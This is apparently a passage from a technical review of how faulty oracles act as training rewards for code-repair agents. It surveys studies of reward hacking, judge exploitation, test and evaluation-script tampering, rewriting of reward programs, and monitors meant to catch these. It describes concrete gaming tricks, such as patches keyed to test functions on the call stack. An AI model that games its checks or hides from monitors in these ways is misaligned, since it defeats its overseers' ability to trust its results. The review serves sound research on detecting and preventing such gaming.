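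Xu and colleagues object to trajectory scorers for this reason. They found that some scorers that did well on one agent's attempts did worse on attempts by another agent, DeepSWE. Trajectory scorers are also risky as training rewards because the repair model writes the trajectory and could learn to describe its patches more persuasively.

Their own scorer, R4P, takes only the issue and four candidate patches as input and predicts which patches are correct. Comparing patches can reveal a mistake that is hard to see in one patch alone, such as a missing default value that another patch includes. On 1,340 agent-written patches, about half of them correct, R4P was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the model it was built from and 76.2% for GPT-5. R4P takes less than a second per patch on average, while tests take minutes.

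Four patches with the same mistake provide no such contrast, and agents often make the same mistake on security bugs. R4P is also less accurate on short patches, and Xu and colleagues suggest withholding the reward from extremely short ones. The developers' fix for mruby changes one condition, so it might then receive no reward.

To test R4P as a reward, researchers trained Mini-SE, an agent that can search and edit code but cannot run it. Each patch received a reward of 1 if R4P judged it correct and 0 otherwise. After training, Mini-SE solved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified, an improvement of 10.0%, apparently in percentage points, over the model it started from. This result comes from the benchmark's tests, which were not used to compute the reward.

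Xu and colleagues conclude that R4P can supervise training without "reward collapse", because the test results rose along with the reward. Random errors in R4P's verdicts would largely average out over many patches, so steady progress at 72% accuracy is plausible. But the run ended before 300 steps. They also report no version of Mini-SE trained on the real tests that came with its R2E-Gym tasks, so it is unknown how much R4P's mistakes held the agent back. R4P did not change during the run, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed scorer may judge patches less reliably as the agent improves.

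## What happens when a repair model is trained against its oracle

A repair model trained on an oracle's verdicts also learns from the wrong ones. Even if the oracle's error rates stayed the same, many of the rewarded patches could be incorrect. Training can also raise the false-acceptance rate, because the model learns to write more of the kinds of incorrect patches that the oracle accepts.

### Selection at fixed error rates

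Google's judge accepted 93% of valid patches and 31% of invalid ones. If these rates hold throughout training and the bugs are so hard that 90 of every 100 patches are invalid, the judge will accept about 28 invalid patches and 9 valid ones, so about 75% of the accepted patches will be invalid.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that the judge accepts an invalid patch. If its errors are independent, it accepts at least one of five invalid patches for the same bug 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵), and at least one in a GRPO group of eight invalid patches 95% of the time. If it accepts exactly one of the eight, that patch gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. Training on a hard bug, where every sampled patch may be invalid, can therefore push the model strongly towards a wrong patch.

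Training may still work if the errors are random. The judge would accept one kind of bad patch in one group and another kind in the next, and the resulting updates would largely cancel out. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, express this as a formula for the average reward:

average reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × c

Here ρ⁺ is the false-acceptance rate, ρ⁻ is the false-rejection rate, and c is 1 for a correct patch and 0 for an incorrect one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant ρ⁺ and leaves the useful signal scaled by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. The model improves, but more slowly, if J is positive, learns nothing if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative.

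For Google's judge, J is 1 − 0.31 − 0.07 = 0.62. By this measure the judge would be a usable reward, even on the hard bugs where 75% of its acceptances are wrong. But the formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept every invalid patch.

### Why the false-acceptance rate rises

In a very simple kind of training, the model learns each round to write the same mix of patches that the judge accepted in the round before. In this example, 10% of the model's patches are valid at the start, and the judge has the error rates above.

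The judge's false acceptances could be random, so that any invalid patch has a 31% chance of passing. Or the judge could have a blind spot. It might always accept a guard at the crash site and always reject other invalid patches, with guards making up 31% of the invalid patches before training. A test before training would give the same error rates in both cases, but the results of training are very different:

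| Round | Random errors: valid patches | Random errors: judge accepts | Blind spot: valid patches | Blind spot: judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 37% | 10% | 37% |
| 1 | 25% | 47% | 25% | 98% |
| 2 | 50% | 62% | 24% | 98% |
| 3 | 75% | 78% | 22% | 98% |
| 4 | 90% | 87% | 21% | 99% |

With random errors, the ratio of valid to invalid patches triples every round. With the blind spot, guards are the only invalid patches left after one round, so the false-acceptance rate rises from 31% to 100%. The share of valid patches then slowly falls, because the judge still rejects 7% of them and never rejects a guard. Someone who watched only the judge's approval rate would think this run was going better than the one with random errors.

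A real judge probably falls between these extremes. Google's judge accepted 56% of the invalid patches that had divided the human raters and 17% of the other invalid patches. If a model trained in this way on those two groups, the false-acceptance rate would rise from 31% to 42% after one round and 50% after two, with no change in the judge.

The difficulty of a correct fix also affects what the model learns. Suppose a patch reaches the judge only after passing the PoC and the tests, and otherwise earns no reward. Guards are easy to write, so perhaps 90% of attempts at one reach the judge. If the judge accepts 31% of those guards, each attempt earns 0.28 on average. A successful root-cause fix earns 0.93 on average, so guards earn more per attempt whenever fewer than 30% of attempts at a root-cause fix succeed. If the judge accepts 56% of guards, that threshold rises to 54%. Even when a judge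 accepts valid patches much more often than guards, training against it can therefore teach a model to stop attempting root-cause fixes on hard bugs.

An oracle can also get worse because the model's mistakes become harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite one example of a verifier, their term for an oracle that supplies rewards. Working without a reference answer, it rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. None of those models had trained against it.

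### Overoptimization

Researchers had measured this problem before they trained coding agents on judges' verdicts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one learned reward model as a stand-in for the truth and optimised language models against other reward models that approximated it. Both scores rose at first. With further optimisation, the approximate score kept rising while the "true" score levelled off and then fell.

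This is called overoptimization, and it can happen even without a bad reward model, because the approximate score can be reliable for the language model's early answers but unreliable for those it gives later in training. The experiment needed a second score that was not part of the reward, since the approximate score alone would have shown only improvement.

The "truth" in that study was a learned model, so the result is limited evidence about human judgement or working code. More recent experiments have used the same design with stricter measures of truth.

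### Gaming in tasks other than coding

The closest parallel to a patch judge comes from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent handles everyday tasks on a simulated phone. *Gaia2* compares each change the agent makes, such as sending an email, with a list of required changes. Exact checks cover details such as which email the agent answered, while a language-model judge checks the wording of messages, because many wordings are acceptable.

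Froger and colleagues used this verifier as a training reward. In search tasks, where the only change is the agent's final answer, the agent learned to fill that answer with increasingly complex material that the judge could not handle, and the judge accepted wrong answers. This gaming appeared where the exact checks had little to catch, so the verdict depended almost entirely on the judge.

Froger and colleagues added another, task-independent check of the answer's style, which stopped this behaviour and prevented further gaming in later runs. They do not report how many runs they did or how often the trick worked, so the case shows that an agent can learn to fool such a judge but not how common this is. The check relied on the trick looking strange. A style check would probably miss an unnecessary guard in a patch, because guards are ordinary code.

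On 450 human-labelled trajectories, a language-model judge alone had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83. Together with the published agreement rate, these figures imply a false-acceptance rate of about 33%, close to that of Google's judge. The published verifier, which combines exact checks with a judge, had a rate below 1%. This strongly supports letting a judge decide only what exact checks cannot.

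#### Rewards that ignore excess

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task for which they could compute the correct answers exactly. A small program allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so the researchers could work out which features determined each decision. A language model had to explain the decision by naming those features. Its true score was high if it named the relevant features and left out the rest.

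They trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against various faulty verifiers and recorded the true score of every output. The true score before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs:

| Verifier used as the reward | Reward at the end of training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
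| Checks how many relevant features the model named | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses a language-model judge to read the explanation | 1.000 | 0.865 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows do not penalise naming irrelevant features. The model learned to name more of them, up to an average of 8.6 out of 10 in one run, and its true score fell while its reward became almost perfect. A repair model could raise its reward in a similar way if the reward counted blocked exploits but did not penalise rejecting legitimate input. A test such as the one for PHP's `range()` function would add that penalty.

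When the verifier checked only the decision, every output soon received the full reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal.

Random errors at the 15% level lowered the true score about as much as the verifiers that the model gamed. Because an explanation involves ten features, about 80% of explanations would contain at least one misreading at that level. But the reward was low in the runs with random errors, so someone watching it would have known that something was wrong, while the reward in the gamed runs gave no sign of a problem.

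The language-model judge did no measurable harm, and the run that used it performed as well by the end as those that used the exact score. This is a fair counterexample to the idea that training against a judge always leads to gaming, though there was only one run and the judge had the fairly narrow task of identifying which features the explanation named.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the test of the verifier in the second row with different software, models and settings. In all ten repetitions, the true score ended below that of the comparison run, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. They tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. The evidence for the direction of the effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size.

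#### Answers that fit only the examples

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), the model receives descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must write a general rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The weaker verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for the trains in the question, so a model can satisfy it by listing each train's direction without finding a general rule.

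The stricter verifier renames the trains and cars and checks the rule again. A rule about red cars still works, but one that just lists names fails.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier that supplied the reward. With the weaker verifier, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The weaker verifier's score then kept rising while the stricter verifier's score stopped improving, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the stricter verifier as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

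This is good causal evidence, although there seems to have been only one run with each verifier. Helff and colleagues' broader claim, that such shortcuts are specific to models trained with this kind of reward, is weaker. The training can lead to shortcuts but does not always do so. Two of the Olmo models trained this way produced none in 1,000 tasks, while a later version that had trained for longer produced 13.

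Across the tested models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the tasks. This fits the argument that a model turns to an easier approach when its attempts at a correct solution rarely succeed.

A patch can likewise fit only its example. Switching the mruby PoC to an array assignment shows that the agent's patch is too narrow, much as renaming the trains shows that an answer only lists them. An oracle that ran such variants would remove much of the reward for a narrow guard, if someone could generate the right variants.

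#### When training collapses

Some models stop attempting the task. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs on maths problems with a language-model judge as the reward. In five of them, the model ended up giving mostly empty answers, which the judge accepted. The model usually settled into this behaviour within about 170 steps.

In other experiments, researchers planted flaws in an arithmetic checker. One flaw made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain trigger word, and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a different trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When a flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it before training.

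### Faulty rewards in general coding

Many programming benchmarks have too few tests and accept some wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured what happens when a model trains on one of them, MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version adds about 105 tests per exercise.

Zhang trained two groups of five runs each, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Every run used the same 250 exercises and lasted 400 steps. Zhang rewarded one group for passing the original tests and the other for passing the further tests, then scored both groups on new exercises with the further tests. Zhang had published the main predictions and analysis method in advance.

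The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the models trained with them were almost as good. On new exercises, models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The share of the reward that went to wrong programs did not grow, even when Zhang continued training for twice as long.

Zhang reviewed all 2,821 cases in which a program earned the reward by passing the weak tests but failed the further tests, and found that about 48% of the programs were wrong. The other failures are weak evidence of a mistake, because automatically generated tests can require behaviour that the exercise never specified. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, so Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests. Two other small models gave broadly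 similar results.

This is some of the best evidence that false acceptances can be persistent without causing much harm, but it may not apply to security patches. In MBPP, a wrong program that passes one exercise's tests usually fails another's, so the model has no general trick to learn. A model trained on security patches could learn to add a guard at the crash site, which can stop the PoC from crashing the program for many different bugs. The models were also small, and Zhang makes no claim about larger ones or longer training.

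A judge was less forgiving than weak tests in one experiment on the same exercises. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with two language-model judges. Each judge received the program and its tests and predicted which tests would pass. The researchers ran the real tests on separate exercises to measure the result:

| Source of the reward | Best score on real tests | Final score on real tests |
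|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The model scored 0.487 before training, so training with even the small judge improved it. But its score peaked early, at step 39, and then declined while the judge's approval kept rising. Plesner and colleagues consider this consistent with overoptimization, but they do not identify any trick the model used. They did only one training run with each judge. Both judges also had an easier task than a patch reviewer, because they could read the tests that defined a correct answer.

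Coding agents can also game a reward by changing the program that calculates it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model's first tries at this failed and it stopped trying for a while, but it later found a way that worked. By the end, it was changing the program in 99.9% of its attempts and correctly solving 1.2% of the problems. In another experiment, only two of eight models learned to do this without first seeing examples. A repair agent should therefore have no write access to the tests, the analyzer's settings or the judge's prompt during training.

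### The case for a noisy verifier

Plesner and colleagues' paper takes its title from another set of experiments, in which they deliberately corrupted real test results. In the main version, they gave each group of programs a fixed chance of having all its test results reversed. When that chance was 20% or less, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the score without noise. At 30%, it was about two points lower.

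Reversing a whole group's results reverses all the advantages in that group. If this happens with probability *p* and the original advantages are *A*, the average advantage is

(1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*)*A*

At 20% noise, 60% of the signal remains, and it still points the right way. This explains why the model can go on learning.

A judge is more likely to misjudge individual patches than to reverse its verdicts on all eight patches in a group, and misjudging individual patches seems to do more harm. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for individual programs with a probability of 10%, the final score fell by 2.1 points for Qwen3 8B and 4.9 points for GLM4 9B, though these figures come from only one or two runs.

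The noise was also new each round, so a program that passed by mistake in one round would usually fail in the next. A judge that accepts a guard as a good fix may well do so every time, and Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their noise does not represent such repeated errors. Their margins were also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise included a loss of up to 2.9 points.

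Other studies of random errors mostly find that models can tolerate them, though not reliably. Gupta and Joshi report that one model scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Another model collapsed at 30%. In a study of code generation, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same J, which is another reason for a security oracle to err towards rejection.

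SWE-RM, R4P and, to a lesser extent, SecCoderX also got good results from training with real, imperfect scorers, as judged by measures that were not part of the reward. These runs are better evidence than experiments with artificial noise, because the errors came from the scorers themselves.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether training against a judge will improve a model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than before training, while those at 92% or more improved it. Yet R4P was right only 72% of the time, and training against it still helped. Google's judge was right on 78% of its sample, so the cited study suggests that training against it would do harm, while the R4P result suggests it could help.

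Run length also matters, because a short run that stays stable is weak evidence about a longer one. R4P's run ended before 300 steps. In the experiment with trains, the two scores did not separate until about step 250, though steps are not equivalent across tasks and models.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that the model can learn to trigger can stop or reverse progress. This distinction reconciles most of the results, including the finding that gaps in MBPP's tests were harmless. But the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

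### What is missing for vulnerability repair

None of the experiments on gaming used vulnerability repair. Gupta and Joshi list the outcomes of 16 studies that trained models on faulty rewards, and none of those concerned vulnerability repair either. SWE-RM and R4P both served as rewards for coding agents, and Froger and colleagues caught an agent gaming its verifier, so Gupta and Joshi's claim that training studies of verification for agents "do not yet exist" is too strong. But none of those three cases involved finding the root cause of a vulnerability.

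The three closest studies each omit part of the necessary experiment. SeCuRepair did not run its patches, SYNTHFIX counted security repairs with the same analyzer that supplied part of the reward, and SecCoderX's models wrote new code instead of repairing existing code.

These studies cannot show whether training against a judge or analyzer raises or lowers the share of root-cause fixes. For now, any answer has to rely on evidence from other tasks and on what untrained repair agents already do.

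In the arithmetic experiments, the damage was greater when the model already used the trigger often, which is good reason for concern about guards. Repair agents already write many guards at the crash site, so training could reinforce this behavior just by rewarding guards more often than root-cause fixes. That could happen on any bug whose root cause is hard to find.

Static analyzers have a similar weakness. The model that Cao and colleagues tested already silenced some alerts without fixing the underlying flaws, and rewarding the model for clean re-scans would reinforce such edits.

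Other factors could reduce gaming. A rubric can require a fix at the source of the defect, so many guards would earn no reward. Tests of intended behaviour can penalise patches that reject too much. If the judge's errors on guards varied enough from bug to bug, their effect might be more like random noise. It is hard to predict how much these factors would offset the incentive to game the judge in practice.

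Researchers could test the oracle's effect directly by training two copies of one repair model on the same vulnerabilities, using a judge's verdict as the reward for one and an execution-based check on many inputs for the other. At five points during training, they could take 50 plausible patches from each copy. Three raters who did not know where the patches came from could then label each one as a root-cause fix or a symptom fix, as Wang and colleagues' raters did.

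At 16 minutes per patch for each rater, labeling the 500 patches would take 400 hours. With 50 patches in each sample, the margin of error for one copy at one point would be up to 14 percentage points, so the experiment could detect only a large shift, which is what the blind-spot example predicts. If the judge's approval rose while the share of root-cause fixes fell, with no such fall in the other copy, that would be strong evidence of gaming.

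## Checking an oracle before, during and after training

Few teams could afford to train a second copy of the repair model and pay for hundreds of expert labels in every run, but cheaper checks can catch many problems. Before training starts, a tester can look for flaws in the oracle that the model is likely to exploit. During training, the tester can compare the reward with a hidden check, and afterwards people can read a sample of the accepted patches.

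### Which of a judge's flaws a model will find

A model can learn to exploit a judge's mistake only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that the judge mistakenly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

Suppose the model writes N answers per training step. Before training, a share p of its answers follow a given pattern, and the judge wrongly accepts a share f of those. Exposure, N × p × f, is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers with that pattern in each early step.

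The experiment used maths problems, so a rule could catch every mistake by the judge by comparing the final number with the reference answer. The patterns were 14 kinds of non-answer that judges are known to sometimes accept, such as a lone "{" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never wrote these on its own, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of it on data containing different amounts of each pattern. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps of 256 answers each, with the judge as the only source of reward.

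At the start of one run, 2.13% of the model's answers claimed that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the result, and the judge accepted 61% of these claims. Another 0.59% gave an empty explanation of why the answer was right, and the judge accepted 90% of those. The exposures were about 3.3 and 1.4, respectively. The model exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim first, from step 60, although the judge was more likely to accept an empty explanation.

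In 12 of 36 main runs across seven judges, the model exploited a flaw. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-acceptance rate in only 6. In the runs with the four main judges, exposure separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones with an AUC of 0.974. The false-acceptance rate alone reached 0.937, so a tester can learn a lot by measuring only that rate.

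The judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether the model would exploit it. Of two related judges, one was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

Lyu and colleagues predict only the first flaw that a model exploits. In three of four runs designed to set exposure against the false-acceptance rate, a second pattern had replaced the first by step 300. Blocking the predicted flaw also delayed exploitation only briefly. When they rejected the leading pattern by rule in two runs, the model began exploiting another 10 and 20 steps later than before.

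To apply the method to patches, a tester could sample them from the untrained repair model, sort the incorrect ones by kind, and measure how often the judge accepts each kind. About 20% of the Codex patches that blocked the PoC in PatchBench were incomplete local checks. If a judge accepted 31% of those, a training step with 256 PoC-blocking patches would reward about 16 incomplete local checks. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in their main runs below an exposure of 1.9, though that threshold may not apply to code.

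With common patterns, the tester also needs to know how often the judge accepts the model's other patches. Under GRPO, a kind of patch gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the group as a whole. Lyu and colleagues capture this in a second score:

p × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here q is the judge's acceptance rate for all of the untrained model's answers. If the judge accepts 31% of guards and 60% of all patches, the score is negative and training should make guards rarer. On hard bugs it might accept only 10% of all patches, which would make the score positive. All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, so a tester should calculate the score separately for easy and hard bugs.

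Sampling takes little compute, since Lyu and colleagues needed only about 5% as many answers as a training run produces. Labelling the patches is much harder because, unlike maths answers, they can't be labelled by a rule. The method can miss a pattern the tester has not thought of, and the evidence comes from one small model with planted patterns.

### Attacking the tests before the model does

Tests that contribute to the reward need a similar audit. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models read the issue, the tests and the beginning of the reference patch, then tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each passing patch and the reference on further inputs, and called a task hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the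 reference on at least one of them.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. A low rate with a weak attacker is therefore little evidence that a stronger repair model would also have a low rate. One patch returned the exact text that a test expected. Another changed the program's behaviour only when it found one of two test functions on the call stack.

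The 57.8% figure probably overstates the danger in training, because a repair model would not see the reference patch. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 could hack 32.0% of the tasks. A patch that behaves differently from the reference is also not always wrong. If we count only differences on inputs described in the issue, the rate with the reference shown falls to 21.8%.

The attacker can also solve the task by accident. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference fix, 31% of the passing patches it wrote as exploits were the same as that fix. An audit that counted every passing patch as an exploit would overstate how often the tests accept incorrect code.

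Rajan found similar failures in data already used for training. SWE-smith, a project that generates coding tasks, released the test-passing trajectories used to train one coding agent. Of 873 patches checked, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference on an input that the issue described. A language model judged 60 of these (6.9% of the total) to be wrong fixes, and no person checked its labels. One wrong fix removed the HTTPS and signature-method checks from a service that issues login tokens, so training on it would have rewarded a new vulnerability.

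### Why a model should not certify the repaired tests

Rajan had a language model write tests to block exploits, asked a judge whether the tests worked, and then checked them by running them. Of the 105 new tests with a clear outcome, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Adding those 65 to the reward would have penalised correct fixes.

The judge was also unreliable. It returned 92 verdicts that a test blocked its exploit, and execution could settle 61 of them. The judge was right in 31 cases. In 14 others the test failed on the reference patch, and in the remaining 16 it passed on both the reference and the exploit, so it didn't block the exploit. In total, 30 of the 61 verdicts were wrong. Even after Rajan filtered out tests that failed on the reference, 16 of 42 were wrong.

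These errors accumulated over whole tasks. In the run without the filter, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Eight tasks are too few to estimate a general rate, but there is little reason to rely on a judge when two test runs can show whether a new test passes on the reference patch and fails on the exploit, as it should.

Rajan later applied this rule to 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data and obtained a working test for 290 of them. The execution checks on the SWE-bench tasks cost $14.36 in model fees and took a few hours of computing. Vulnerability tests would take more computing time if the projects take longer to build.

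Execution can also give wrong results if the scripts are faulty. An early version of Rajan's pipeline loaded the wrong text for 19 of 20 exploits. Another script applied the parts of a patch that it could, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither mistake produced an error message. A patch that does not apply completely should stop the audit, and a skipped test should count as a failure.

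### Comparing the reward with a hidden check

Once training starts, the tester needs a measure of correctness that never affects the reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a leaky evaluator to supply the reward and a strict one only for auditing. For security patches, the separate measure could combine PoC variants with a comparison against a reference build.

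At regular intervals, the tester scores the same patches with the oracle and the hidden check, then subtracts the hidden check's pass rate from the oracle's. If the two checks scored different patches, the gap might only mean that one set of bugs was easier. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long programming tasks, similarly measures reward hacking as the difference between pass rates on visible and hidden tests.

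Suppose the hidden check is perfect and a share v of the patches is valid. If the oracle has a false-acceptance rate a and a false-rejection rate r, then

gap = a(1 − v) − rv

With the error rates of Google's judge and 10% of patches valid, the gap is already 27 percentage points before training. Its initial size therefore mostly reflects the judge and the difficulty of the bugs.

A change in the gap is more informative. If the judge's error rates stay the same while the model improves, the gap shrinks. It widens if the model writes fewer valid patches, if the judge accepts more of the invalid ones, or if the judge rejects fewer of the valid ones, though here that last change can widen it by no more than 7 points. So if the gap widens by more than 7 points while the hidden score rises or stays level, the judge's false-acceptance rate has gone up.

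The earlier example of a judge with random errors and a judge with a blind spot for guards gives these gaps, in percentage points:

| Round | Random errors | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27 | 27 |
| 1 | 22 | 73 |
| 2 | 12 | 75 |
| 3 | 3 | 76 |
| 4 | −3 | 77 |

One round is enough to tell the two judges apart. Real training would change the gap more gradually.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a set of experiments on gaming in reinforcement learning, the true score stopped rising in two models when cheating began and fell in two others. A true score can also level off without cheating, for example because the model has reached the limit of its ability. If the reward is still rising when the true score levels off, someone should read the patches that have recently started to receive it.

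Small samples also produce false alarms. With 200 patches, the margin of error on each pass rate can be about 7 points. Lyu and colleagues, who also evaluated 200 answers at a time, counted a pattern as exploited only after it rose by at least 5 points in two consecutive evaluations. A similar rule would suit the gap between pass rates.

At the build times seen in AIxCC, building 200 patches would take between one and 27 hours of machine time per evaluation, before any tests run. The hidden check can also miss the same bad patches as the oracle. If training produced more symptom fixes like those that passed Wang and colleagues' fuzzing, the oracle and hidden-check scores would both rise and the gap between them would stay small. A widening gap is therefore much stronger evidence of gaming than a steady gap is evidence that there is none.

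### Watching how the agent gets its patch

A hidden test also cannot detect an agent that copies the official fix, because the copied patch works. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, examines such shortcuts in coding agents that train on test results. The team had already removed later commits from the version history and disabled network access where a task did not need it. It then had an automated reviewer label what the agent did in each trajectory:

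| Behaviour | Share of trajectories | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieved the existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looked up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searched the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Overfitted to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampered with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampered with the evaluation scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |

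Agents rarely retrieved a solution, but attempts in which they did had a pass rate 12 points above average, so training would tend to reinforce this shortcut. Attempts that used several other shortcuts had lower pass rates, and the team infers that its precautions had made those shortcuts less rewarding. This is likely but uncertain, because an agent may tamper with tests mainly on bugs it cannot solve, and tampering could still raise its chance of passing on those bugs.

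The team next added a monitor to the training of a Qwen model. It recorded the commands, network requests, version-control operations and edits in each trajectory, and penalised those that matched a list of suspicious patterns. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts in a sample of trajectories, and the team added recurring ones to the list. The style check that stopped the gaming in *Gaia2* was also a response to observed behaviour, but it targeted one trick, whereas the Qwen Team kept adding to its list as the model changed.

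The results, averaged over three SWE-bench variants, were:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. Late in that run, the pass rate could stay high while the rate of passing without shortcuts dropped sharply.

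The improvement is large, but the same monitor supplied the penalty and classified successes as clean. A model that had learned a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would also look clean. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites evidence that training against a monitor can make a model either more honest or better at hiding from it. A stronger test would run both models in an environment without network access or version history and compare their pass rates.

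The monitor would also miss the agent's mruby patch, because ordinary debugging with no suspicious commands could produce it. *The Verification Horizon* acknowledges that pass-or-fail rewards cannot distinguish a root-cause repair from one that suppresses the symptom. A tester could flag every patch that only adds a check on the crash stack, but penalising them all would also discourage correct fixes there. It would be safer to plot the share of such patches and send some to a reviewer when it rises.

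Simple measurements such as code length can reveal that a model is gaming its judge. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, judges that looked at code and screenshots led the models to write longer and longer code. Models trained with a judge that operated the page in a browser scored higher on tests, and their code length stayed stable.

### How many accepted patches to read

After training, experts should read a random sample of the patches that the oracle accepted, even if every automatic measure looks good. If 5% of the accepted patches are bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that number must be no more than 0.05:

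n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

The reviewers therefore need 59 patches. The number rises quickly for rarer failures. The table uses Wang and colleagues' estimate of 16 minutes per review:

| Share of accepted patches that are bad | Patches to read | Hours, one reviewer | Hours, three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 8 | 23 |
| 5% | 59 | 16 | 47 |
| 2% | 149 | 40 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 80 | 239 |

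If a check of 59 patches finds no bad ones, the rate of bad patches is unlikely to be above 5%, but it could still be 2% or 3%. Finding one bad patch is not alarming, since a 5% rate would produce about three on average.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every bad patch. If they miss 30%, only 3.5% of the patches will look bad to them, and they will need to read 85 patches. Patches for the same bug often share a mistake, so the sample should include only one patch per bug where possible.

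A second sample can target the patches most likely to be bad, such as those that only add a guard, those for hard bugs, and those on which the judge and the hidden check disagree. This should find more bad patches per hour, but the tester can't use it to estimate the overall rate. Reviewers should also read accepted patches that the same model wrote before training, without knowing which patches came from before and which from after. Without that comparison, the tester can't tell whether a 10% rate of bad patches after training is better or worse than before.

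### Using a model to find gaming

Language models could help choose which trajectories people read. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how well models recognise gaming. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 coding trajectories, of which 249 are benign. The others contain 54 types of gaming, including weakened tests, hard-coded answers and needlessly poor code. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, and three software engineers checked them.

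GPT-5.2, the best detector, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it saw one trajectory at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for gamed trajectories and one for benign ones, each combining precision and recall. The paper also describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but the score, as the paper defines it, does not measure that.

By that definition, random guessing would score about 50% on TRACE's mix. A detector with no false alarms would reach 45% by catching only one gamed trajectory in eight. The single-trajectory result is therefore poor, and a clean verdict from such a detector would be weak evidence that a trajectory is benign.

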